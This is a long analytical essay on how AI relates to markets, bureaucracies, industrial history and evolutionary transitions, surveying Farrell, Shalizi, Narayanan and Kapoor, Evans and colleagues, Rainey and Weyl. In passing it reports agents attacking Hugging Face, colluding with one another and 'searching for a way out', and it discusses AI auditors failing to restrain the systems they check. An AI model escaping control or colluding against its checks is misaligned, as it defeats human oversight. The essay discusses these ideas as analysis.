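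The *Science* article compares large models with older cultural and social technologies. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, change how people pass on what they know. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, reorganise what people know so that millions of strangers can coordinate. A large model does some of both, since it gives people access to what others have written and recombines it on request.

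Both kinds of technology depend on abilities they lack. Humans and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models when the evidence changes and set themselves new goals. A library does none of these things, though it would be useless if nobody did them. Farrell and colleagues put large models in the same class as the library. In their view, a system that only predicts text makes things up because it has no conception of truth and falsity. They also think more data and computing power will not turn the same design into an agent. They accept that some other artificial system might one day have the missing abilities, because brains have them and are physical.

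They also suggest why so many people see AI as an agent. Humans find it hard to think about very large systems and easy to think about characters, so they tell stories about Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and the law treats companies as persons. A chatbot that calls itself "I" encourages the same habit. This explains how people could be wrong about chatbots, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people also see agents where agents exist.

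### The people behind the text

Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers during training. The software mediates the relation, so neither side sees the other and the letter seems to come from the machine. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives the example of a programmer who asks a model for a search pattern and unknowingly consults the people who used to answer questions on the website Stack Overflow.

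Researchers with access to a model and its training text can estimate the connection, so the claim is more than a figure of speech. They use influence functions, which approximate how much more probable a given output would have become if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training. At a workshop, Shalizi (2026) showed one such trace in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*; the document was Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The relation is thin, since the author does not know about it, cannot refuse it and usually earns nothing from it. But markets also connect people who have never met, such as the person who picks the cotton for a shirt and the person who wears it.

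Shalizi compares worrying that language models will become uncontrollable to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in alphabets, conventions and chains of reasoning. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet use it. On this account, large models make intellect available rather than intelligence. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the computer scientist Ben Recht prefers Shalizi's later phrase "mechanized tradition" to "artificial intelligence", because so much of culture, from small talk to scientific papers, already follows formulas.

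The distinction between programs and organisations was blurred from the start of AI research. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program that proved theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. As Shalizi retells it, Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each an index card with one part of the program on it. They called on one another in the order the program required, and proved the theorems. Simon, who had worked as a government official and later won a Nobel prize in economics, thought of offices, markets and computers as varieties of what he called complex information processing.

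### Grain, grades and who gains

According to Farrell and Shalizi, these systems all use coarse-graining, which means summarizing a complex thing by keeping some of its features and discarding the rest. The price of copper, for example, reflects strikes, new mines and many factories' plans, but a buyer needs to know only the price. Macaques use something similar. Their signals of submission add up to a rough record of who would beat whom in a fight, so they don't have to remember every encounter.

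A coarse-graining is lossy because it gives the same label to many different situations, so nobody can work back from the label to the situation. The loss is often harmless but sometimes disastrous. Farrell and colleagues point to central banks that, before 2008, watched a few key variables, found them stable, and paid little attention to the housing market. Losses also tend to fall on some people more than others, which makes coarse-graining a matter of power.

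Farrell and Shalizi take their best example from *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon's book on Chicago. In the nineteenth century, grain from thousands of farms went into the city's tall storage buildings, called elevators. A national market needed standard grades so that distant buyers could order wheat without inspecting it. The grades made trade much easier, but also let elevator owners profit by mixing grain of different qualities.

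For example, suppose first-grade wheat may contain up to 3 per cent dirt and second-grade wheat up to 8 per cent. A clean bushel is worth $1.06 to a miller, and each per cent of dirt lowers its value by 2 cents. Millers cannot inspect each lot, so they pay what the dirtiest wheat allowed in each grade is worth, which is $1.00 a bushel for first grade and $0.90 for second. Two farmers bring 1,000 bushels each.

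| Invented example | Dirt | Grade | Worth to a miller | Price under the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer A's 1,000 bushels | 1% | First | $1,040 | $1,000 |
| Farmer B's 1,000 bushels | 5% | Second | $960 | $900 |
| The two lots mixed | 3% | First | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The elevator owner pays the farmers $1,900, mixes the lots, and sells the resulting 2,000 bushels, which just meet the first grade, for $2,000. The miller gets full value for the money, so the owner's $100 comes entirely from the farmers, $40 from A and $60 from B. The owner makes this profit without lying to anyone, because no one else can see both lots and has somewhere to mix them.

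Real farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter. They could at least read the rule they were fighting over, and they eventually made some progress. Illinois put grain inspection in Chicago under public officials in 1871, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to cap the elevators' storage charges.

The same reasoning applies to a public office that uses a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for emergency help with their rent. Of these, 900 have common cases, such as a lost job, and 100 have unusual ones, such as a carer whose mother's foreign pension has stopped. Caseworkers decide 92 per cent of both kinds correctly, so they make 72 mistakes among the common cases and 8 among the unusual ones. A model trained on past decisions gets 96 per cent of the common cases right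 but only 70 per cent of the unusual ones, so it makes 36 mistakes among the common cases and 30 among the unusual ones.

The office's total falls from 80 mistakes to 66, so its annual report will show an improvement. Most people are better off, but mistakes among the unusual cases have nearly quadrupled. Farrell and Shalizi argue that this pattern follows from how developers build statistical models, which do well on average by giving up some accuracy in rare situations. If the model could pick out the 100 unusual cases and pass them to caseworkers, total mistakes would drop to 44, fewer than either would make alone. But the model may give no sign that a case is unusual, though researchers are working on ways to measure its uncertainty.

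A letting agency can also gain the elevator owner's advantage. If it submits 300 applications a year for its tenants, it will learn which phrases get a borderline case approved, while a tenant who applies once will not. The refused carer is also worse off than the Illinois farmer in one respect. The farmer could read the 3 per cent rule, but nobody, including the office's staff, can say exactly which details the model discarded.

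Farrell and Shalizi were arguing partly against people who expect AI to remove this sort of trouble by replacing officials altogether. These people think a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's orders, and that officials distort those orders as they pass them down but machines would not. Shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of the two asked somebody close to Elon Musk's cost-cutting project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary.

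The plan misunderstands what officials do. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, had to choose between helping people at once and stimulating the wider economy. A computer can maximise

a × (immediate relief) + b × (economic stimulus)

once somebody has chosen a and b. No amount of computing says what a and b should be, and officials face small versions of that choice at every level. Nor would the distortion stop. Chinese provincial officials already improve the statistics by which Beijing judges them, and if Beijing relied on a model's reports, they could start writing documents for the model to read. Farrell and Shalizi's own guess, which they call hesitant, is that bureaucracies with AI in them will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

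### The Long Industrial Revolution

If AI is a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, the upheaval that Vinge forecast may not be new. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the Singularity had already happened, as the Industrial Revolution. He found the usual signs in it: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed beyond recognition, distance shrank, and people fused with machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems for processing information, with a drive to bring more of the world inside themselves. Shalizi settled for the word "drive" because he thought "agenda" or "purpose" would make the systems sound too human.

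The post was half a joke, and it claimed the Singularity was over by the end of 1918. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, instead treats mechanised factories, electricity, computers and AI as stages of one long transformation that is still going on, which he and Shalizi now call the Long Industrial Revolution. He argues that new machines spread slowly during this period because each required people to rearrange their work and institutions, and people fought over who would benefit.

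Farrell and colleagues list institutions that made earlier technologies tolerable, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking. People had to build these institutions, and they first had to find out what was going wrong. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, recalls the journalist Henry Mayhew, who found that hundreds of Londoners lived by gathering bones, rags and cigar ends from the streets. Farrell worries that the equivalent research on AI will now depend on money from AI companies, which would rather smooth the transition than question it.

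The same history can support a very different forecast. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's idea that economic history is a sequence of "growth modes", each much faster than the one before. If industry was one such mode, an even faster one may follow. Farrell and Shalizi place AI inside the industrial mode, while someone who follows Hanson could place it at the start of the next. The past two centuries fit both readings equally well. The two hundred years that industrial transformation has taken so far are also weak evidence about the speed of a later stage if machines do some of the inventing.

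### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the most developed argument about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked about this in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI might transform mental work as earlier industrial revolutions transformed physical work, but over decades.

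The main distinction is between invention and adoption. O'Reilly's *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* includes Narayanan's own four-stage summary. Researchers first improve what models can do. Companies then turn models into products, which is difficult because people expect software to do the same thing every time and language models don't. Early users work out what the products are good for and where they fail. The fourth stage, in which whole industries and sometimes laws adapt, is the slowest. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the fourth.

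Electricity is the standard precedent. Steam-powered factories had one large engine, and owners who just replaced it with an electric one gained little. The gains came once they realised that electricity could drive many small machines wherever they were needed. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention, the AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as early adoption.

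Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis on AI improving itself. In 2025, in a passage that Farrell quotes, they explained that they said little about it because better technical design could not remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in July, said that the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI improving itself, and that people should take that possibility seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had described their thesis as a worldview and warned against abandoning it because one new model disappointed. That was sensible advice, but it left unclear what could count against the thesis. Narayanan's concession means that at least a discontinuity would.

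Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their other views. In the same lecture, Narayanan maintained that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. Another, from August, reports that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies. That limit may be temporary, given how much of the work the 936 agents already did by themselves.

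Bottlenecks do slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, courts and air traffic control. They are much weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or customer. Narayanan noticed that his own field was having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. If AI speeds up its own development, it will probably do so where adoption is quickest, so slow adoption elsewhere is little protection against an intelligence explosion. Slow adoption would still delay the later effects on everyone's work, unless the new systems found ways around the institutions holding them up.

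Others think speed is the wrong thing to argue about. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Farrell agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about delay, but finds that, as computer scientists, they have few specific arguments about the social consequences. He asks who gains and who loses from a new summary of the world, and the losses can begin long before adoption is complete.

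### Systems that pursue goals

When the *Science* article appeared, most people knew AI as a chatbot. Companies now sell agents trained with reinforcement learning to reach a goal over hours or days. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that agency comes in different kinds and levels, that it is central to how intelligence develops, and that systems with some degree of agency create risks of their own. If that is right, it may be a category error to treat such a system as a library.

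The two stages of training have different aims, which matters here. The first maximises

Σ log p(next fragment | text so far)

summed over the training text, so the model comes to resemble what people wrote. Shalizi builds his case on this stage. A prompt, he argues, only changes which part of the distribution the output comes from. Telling a model to "be an agent" produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and this is no more an agent than a description of rain is wet. He adds that models lack goals even in the way that a thermostat has one.

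In reinforcement learning the aim is usually closer to

average score − β × (distance from the first-stage model)

where β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift from the original. When β is small, success counts for much more than resemblance to anything a person wrote. Shalizi half grants this in a footnote, where he says that a developer can deliberately train a model on a different distribution from that of its source text, and that training on human ratings does so to some extent.

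The thermostat comparison has become less convincing. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and acts on the difference. A coding agent runs the tests, reads which ones failed, changes the program and runs them again until they pass. Shalizi could answer that the goal belongs to the whole arrangement of model, tools and tests, and that the model alone still only produces text. That may be true, but companies sell the whole arrangement, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were arrangements of this kind.

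Farrell and Shalizi reply that a language model is not itself an optimiser, even though an optimiser adjusted it during training. They also cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models become less coherent the longer they reason, and that making the models larger does not easily fix this. An agent's failure may therefore be more like an industrial accident than a plot. This is a useful corrective to stories about scheming machines, but incoherence has not stopped agents from finishing very long tasks, such as the mathematical problem they solved in September.

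After that summer's security incidents, Farrell wrote that misleading metaphors were driving much of the debate, and that AI is best understood as one more shock in the Long Industrial Revolution. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, an interview with the political economist Tim Sahay (2026), he argued that AI recombines existing knowledge more than it makes open-ended discoveries. He also said that researchers who see themselves as midwives to new intelligent beings worry about alignment and neglect ordinary cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point about security. But, as the objection holds, ordinary security has to be much better when the software it contains is searching for a way out.

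Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick offer a sociological reply, denying that agency is purely a property of an individual. What an agent can do depends on the people who give it a task, a budget and access to other computers. This view helps in deciding who is responsible, but it does less to show that people remain in control, because employees also get their power from an organisation and some still use it to embezzle.

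The best reply was already in Shalizi's 2010 post. A market has no intentions, yet it expands and can ruin people whom nobody meant to harm. On this view, an AI system could push steadily towards an outcome without wanting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since their argument doesn't require a conscious machine. But the reply replaces the comparison with a card catalogue, which nobody fears, with a comparison to markets, which many people have feared. Pueyo's firms even drive out their own owners without having any intentions. Calling AI a social technology like a market therefore classifies it without settling how dangerous it is.

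Some parts of the thesis are more likely than others to apply to future AI. The remarks about truth, invented facts and thousands of human raters describe the language models of early 2025. The claim that scaling will not produce agents was a forecast about larger versions of the same design, and it has never been tested cleanly because companies added reinforcement learning and tools as well as computing power. The trade-off between common and rare cases should hold for any statistical model, including a much more capable one built from today's. It might not hold in the same form for a system that could recognise an unusual case and seek more information, as a good caseworker does.

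Any superintelligence would have to simplify a world larger than itself, so it would have blind spots, and no calculation could tell it how to weigh goals that have no common measure. Farrell and Shalizi are right that these limits rule out a perfect administrator. But a successor to humanity would only need to understand the world better than its rivals, as humans did when they took over most of the planet with a very simplified picture of it.

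## Superintelligence as a society of people and machines

Humans took over the planet in groups, and some people expect superintelligence to be a group as well. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts a society of people and agents, a new kind of entity that would grow out of existing human society. It rejects the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself until it is godlike. James Evans also co-wrote the earlier *Science* article that compared large models with markets and bureaucracies. Benjamin Bratton is a philosopher of technology, Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a computer scientist, and all three belong to a research team at Google.

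In August 2026, leading AI developers said that machines were starting to accelerate their own evolution, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Their description differs from Evans and colleagues' view of superintelligence as a society, but the two are compatible, because agents that design better agents would also form a society. Evans and colleagues add that people would remain members of it, which is the part of their view most open to doubt.

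### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than a better individual brain. Among primates, they say, intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside people's heads. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

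Large language models come next in this series, and Evans and colleagues regard them as compressed social intelligence. *Machine, organism and language* similarly argues from the history of technology that AI automates patterns of human cooperation, not the intelligence of a biological brain.

Agüera y Arcas had already developed the idea in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He cites an experiment in which most people, even bicycle owners, could not draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. He thinks individuals are only "smart-ish" and feel cleverer than they are because they live among things other people worked out. He concludes that humanity is already superintelligent as a group.

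The history shows that organisation matters, but it doesn't rule out that brains matter too. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human ones, also live in groups but have never invented writing. The claim about primates is also disputed, since some later comparisons found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. The earlier leaps all happened among creatures whose brains could change only over many thousands of years, so reorganising the group was the only quick way to become cleverer. A company, by contrast, can make a single model larger or train it for longer within months.

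### Intelligence without a single scale

Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a human. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the same argument in 2017. He wrote that if intelligence were a single scale, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on it, and that nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expected many strange new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

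Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but superintelligence does not need one. A system would have to beat the best people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best lawyers at law, but nobody would have to add the results together. To rule out such a system, Kelly also has to claim that no single one could be so good at so many things. He based that claim on an engineering trade-off, in which a general-purpose tool always does each job worse than a specialised one. This was more persuasive in 2017, when a program that played Go did nothing else. The same language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate poetry. Agüera y Arcas, who otherwise agrees with Kelly, thinks AI became general as soon as developers trained models to predict text of every kind.

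Power also does not require being better at everything. People decide whether to cut down a wood, even though squirrels are better at finding acorns.

Kelly's better objection was to "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age by thinking alone, because it requires experiments that take months or years. Waiting for them would slow any superintelligence's work on curing diseases, but it would slow a society of minds as much as a single one.

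### Conversations inside a model

Some surprising evidence for the social view comes from inside individual reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models with the same origins. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check the working for four features of conversation: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling the disagreement.

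The reasoning models' working was much more like a conversation than that of ordinary models, even when the researchers accounted for its greater length. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer a question, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. Gemini also divided the working into separate voices, and in one chemistry problem it found five, including one that checked the work sceptically and one that recalled similar reactions.

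Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. Gemini can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but this does not establish that text written by one model contains distinct speakers.

The researchers' next experiment changed what happened inside a model. In a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and that occurs mostly in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to reach a target from a few given numbers. For example, it might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is

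(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 per cent to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its results and abandoned bad approaches more often, but the researchers estimate that these behaviours explain only about a fifth of the gain.

In the same experiment, strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. This makes the result look less social, since most of the large gain seems to come from something particular to surprise, perhaps a tendency to stop and look again.

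Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on these puzzles by reinforcement learning, with the score

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

The score did not reward conversation. Over 250 rounds, accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and the model's working contained more questions and disagreements. By round 120, it included two distinct voices and the word "we". Changes of perspective became less common after about round 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

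Finally, before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions written as monologues. After 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the Qwen models trained on dialogues got 38 per cent of puzzles right, against 28 per cent for those trained on monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the scores were 40 per cent and 18 per cent after 150 rounds. But a Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

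Evans and colleagues take this to mean that models have rediscovered that reasoning is a social process. Kim and colleagues are more careful, and decline to say whether a model's working is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imitating such a discussion. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that conversation is a useful form for reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models which begin their working with "Okay" or "Alright", rather than "Let" or "To", backtrack more, write more and do better at mathematics. These openings probably start the model on a style of writing that tends to go with careful checking, rather than starting a discussion within a simulated group.

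If reasoning models had learned to simulate several minds, they might also be good at working out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better at this than ordinary ones. This result isn't decisive, because arguing with oneself about arithmetic takes a different skill from working out others' beliefs. Still, human groups do well partly because their members know different things, while all the voices in a model's working draw on the same stored knowledge. Those voices are good evidence that models reason in a form they learned from people, but they do little to show that reasoning takes more than one reasoner.

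### When parts become a whole

Evans and colleagues compare the coming society to a major evolutionary transition, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, units that used to reproduce separately join into a larger unit and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information hold them together. This is how single cells became animals and plants, and how solitary insects became colonies. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is the next such transition, a partnership between humans and machines.

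The comparison between a society and an organism is looser than it sounds. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey separates transitions that change how information is stored from those that also produce a new individual, meaning something that natural selection acts on as a whole. Such individuals must differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. Language and writing clearly changed how people store information, but whether they produced a new individual is much less clear. Agüera y Arcas points out that New Yorkers could no more survive alone than a cell from someone's body could. But a couple can leave New York and raise children in Ohio, while a liver cell can't leave the body and reproduce on its own. Biologists have suggested that early human tribes became individuals in Rainey's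 sense, though *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes such proposals as speculative.

An experiment in Rainey's article shows how a group can start to evolve as a unit before it is one. His colleagues mixed equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells, so that each well glowed yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, used each to start two new wells, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds the yellow communities had survived. In a second set, where the researchers chose the 30 wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every time. The researchers imposed the grouping by deciding which wells would have descendants; the bacteria had done nothing to become a group.

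Rainey thinks a society could do the same to people and their AI. Suppose everybody had to carry an AI device, and every child received a copy of the parents' software. Each pairing of person and AI would produce offspring that resembled it, and some pairings would leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, selection would favour people and machines that worked well together and could no longer manage without each other. He thinks this could be done quite soon, and worries that somebody might arrange it for bad purposes.

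In September 2025, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg argued that a merger might happen without any such rule. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems keep changing each other, and many people find it harder to manage without AI. In the future they imagine, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says humans could become "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity". The early signs show that people depend on AI, as they do on electricity, but not yet that people and AI reproduce as a unit.

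Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writes that in every known case of these transitions, the parts gradually lost their independence. His main example is the complex cell, which began when two microbes joined. One became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy and has lost most of its genes. He suggests that humans might end up like mitochondria, necessary but subordinate. Having invented AI would not protect them, because selection acts on the whole, regardless of which part came first.

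Hochberg finds the prospect less alarming, because the loss of autonomy in past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability benefits the cell as a whole, and humans in this analogy are the mitochondrion, which gave up its autonomy. Rainey also describes a worse outcome. A few cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, have escaped their original host and now spread between animals as separate lineages. These tumours arose entirely from devils and kill devils, which makes them a clear biological example of a successor that originates within the population it threatens.

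Natural selection on people is also slow. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and few people who expect superintelligence think it will take that long. Rainey's faster route is through companies, which compete but don't normally reproduce. If a firm stored its routines and decisions in an AI system, somebody could copy the system and hire new staff around it, producing a descendant of the firm. Markets would favour the systems that copied well, and the firms would probably keep the employees who followed the system's instructions. Even that would not make the result superintelligent, since an evolutionary individual, such as an oak tree, need not be able to think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI individual would need to count as a single thinker.

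### Superintelligences that already exist

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. The abstract of his Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as examples, all of which can do things that no individual can. Weyl sees AI as another way of mapping and extending human relationships, and he thinks engineers build worse systems when they picture it as a rival. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that digital systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and not very useful because they have no place in how people work.

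These institutions depend on what Weyl calls common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that they know. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs in public. Weyl argues that social media have damaged this kind of knowledge, because people see posts without knowing who else has seen them or what other groups think.

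His own designs are meant to repair it. He admires Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that groups people by their opinions and then looks for statements that several opposed groups accept. Columbia's Data Science Institute, which hosted Weyl in December 2025, reports that he wants to label every post with the communities that endorse or reject it. Communities could then pay to promote material that brings their members together, and platforms would rely less on advertisers. He would also give workers a better view of the whole they belong to, as Japanese car makers did after the war by telling assembly-line workers how their jobs fitted into the rest of production.

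These are sensible proposals, and most of them would be worth trying even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. The claim that superintelligences already exist is weaker. A corporation can build an airliner, which no individual could, but it hires a mathematician when it needs to solve a hard mathematical problem. Adding people does not reliably produce better thinking than the best person can manage alone. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a single game of chess over the internet against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, discussing each move and voting on it. They played very well but lost, and a chess program on a phone would now beat both sides. If "superintelligence" covers every organisation that outperforms an individual, the word no longer identifies what people hope for or fear.

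### Whether the society would need its people

Evans and colleagues borrow the word "centaur" for a person working with AI. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or mixed groups might form and dissolve several times a day. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of this. They expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, where one trillion would mean 125 for each person. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different parts of the work and merge the results.

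The best-known centaurs, or teams of humans and machines, played chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. For some years a good human partner made a chess program stronger, but the programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds next to nothing. Chess is narrower than most work and its goal is fixed, but people who expect centaurs to last need some reason to think that other work will turn out differently.

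Speed gives the other members of such a society a reason to leave people out. Suppose people do a share f of some job, and agents do the rest s times faster than people could. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If people keep a tenth of the work and agents do the rest a thousand times faster, the job goes about ten times faster than before. If people do none of it, the job goes a thousand times faster. A firm that kept its people would be competing with firms a hundred times as fast. People might still be worth the delay where their judgment mattered enough, but somebody would have to pay for it, and competition of the kind Pueyo describes punishes firms that do.

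Weyl's comparison with corporations hides this difference. A corporation cannot get rid of people, because it consists of them. It needs workers who can strike and customers who can go elsewhere, and it exists in law only because courts recognize it. People can reform corporations largely because of that dependence. Agents now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, but they do not consist of people, and robots might one day do the repairs.

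For now the dependence is strong. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) presents this as a sign of how far institutions have fallen behind the technology. The shutdown also shows that a few people could still switch off a large part of the society of agents that quickly, and everyone else in that society, including the customers, had no say in it.

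### Roles and checks

Evans and colleagues propose building institutions for AI agents as carefully as the agents themselves. They think training on human ratings resembles a parent correcting a child and could not work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being good. A court, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury are roles with known duties, whoever fills them. Agents could have roles too, and some would check others. An AI at the labour department might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one belonging to the courts might test whether the executive branch's risk assessments were constitutional.

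Weyl and colleagues suggest more specific measures. Agents would start with small exchanges and earn trust through a record of good conduct, as strangers do. Governments would keep permanent records of decisions made with AI so that legislatures could inspect them. Ordinary people would have free legal models to help them contest official decisions as quickly as offices make them. The last proposal would help someone like the carer refused help with rent, provided that a human or a better model eventually hears the appeal. Weyl and colleagues note that some of the poorest people in India have lost their food rations because of failures in the national biometric identity system.

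A check works only if the checker notices mistakes that the other party misses. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, and an auditing system misses one in ten of those mistakes. If the systems fail independently, only one good applicant in a hundred is wrongly rejected after the audit. If both run on copies of the same model, the auditor may overlook the same mistakes the hiring system makes, leaving the figure close to one in ten. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so independent auditors may be scarce.

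The checker also needs a motive to object. Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, who set the branches of government against one another. James Madison expected this to work because ambitious officeholders would defend their own powers. A human judge also has a reputation to lose and has to live under the law afterwards. It is unclear what would give an AI judge a similar motive, or what would stop it from teaming up with the systems it was supposed to restrain, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did with one another.

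Even a perfect balance of power among machines would not secure a place for people. The American founders balanced Congress, the president and the courts quite successfully, but for more than seventy years the arrangement left millions of people enslaved because they held none of those powers. Evans and colleagues say that humans will hold roles alongside agents in the new institutions. Those roles would protect people only if they included powers that the agents could not take away or work around, such as control over electricity and chips. People would have to secure those powers while the agents still needed their help.

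## Who holds each view and how it spreads

Whether people secure those powers in time depends partly on what the people building AI want. In September 2025, an invitation-only symposium was devoted to Daniel Faggella's idea of a worthy successor. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, objected that AI could just be a tool for humans. Sigal Samuel, who described the event for Vox, remarked that this would be a normal thing to say in most circles. An earlier gathering took place in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella told a journalist that it was about "posthuman transition", not AI that serves people forever. These events show that the idea has followers with money and connections, but attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson objected to the idea and the journalist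 was there to write about it.

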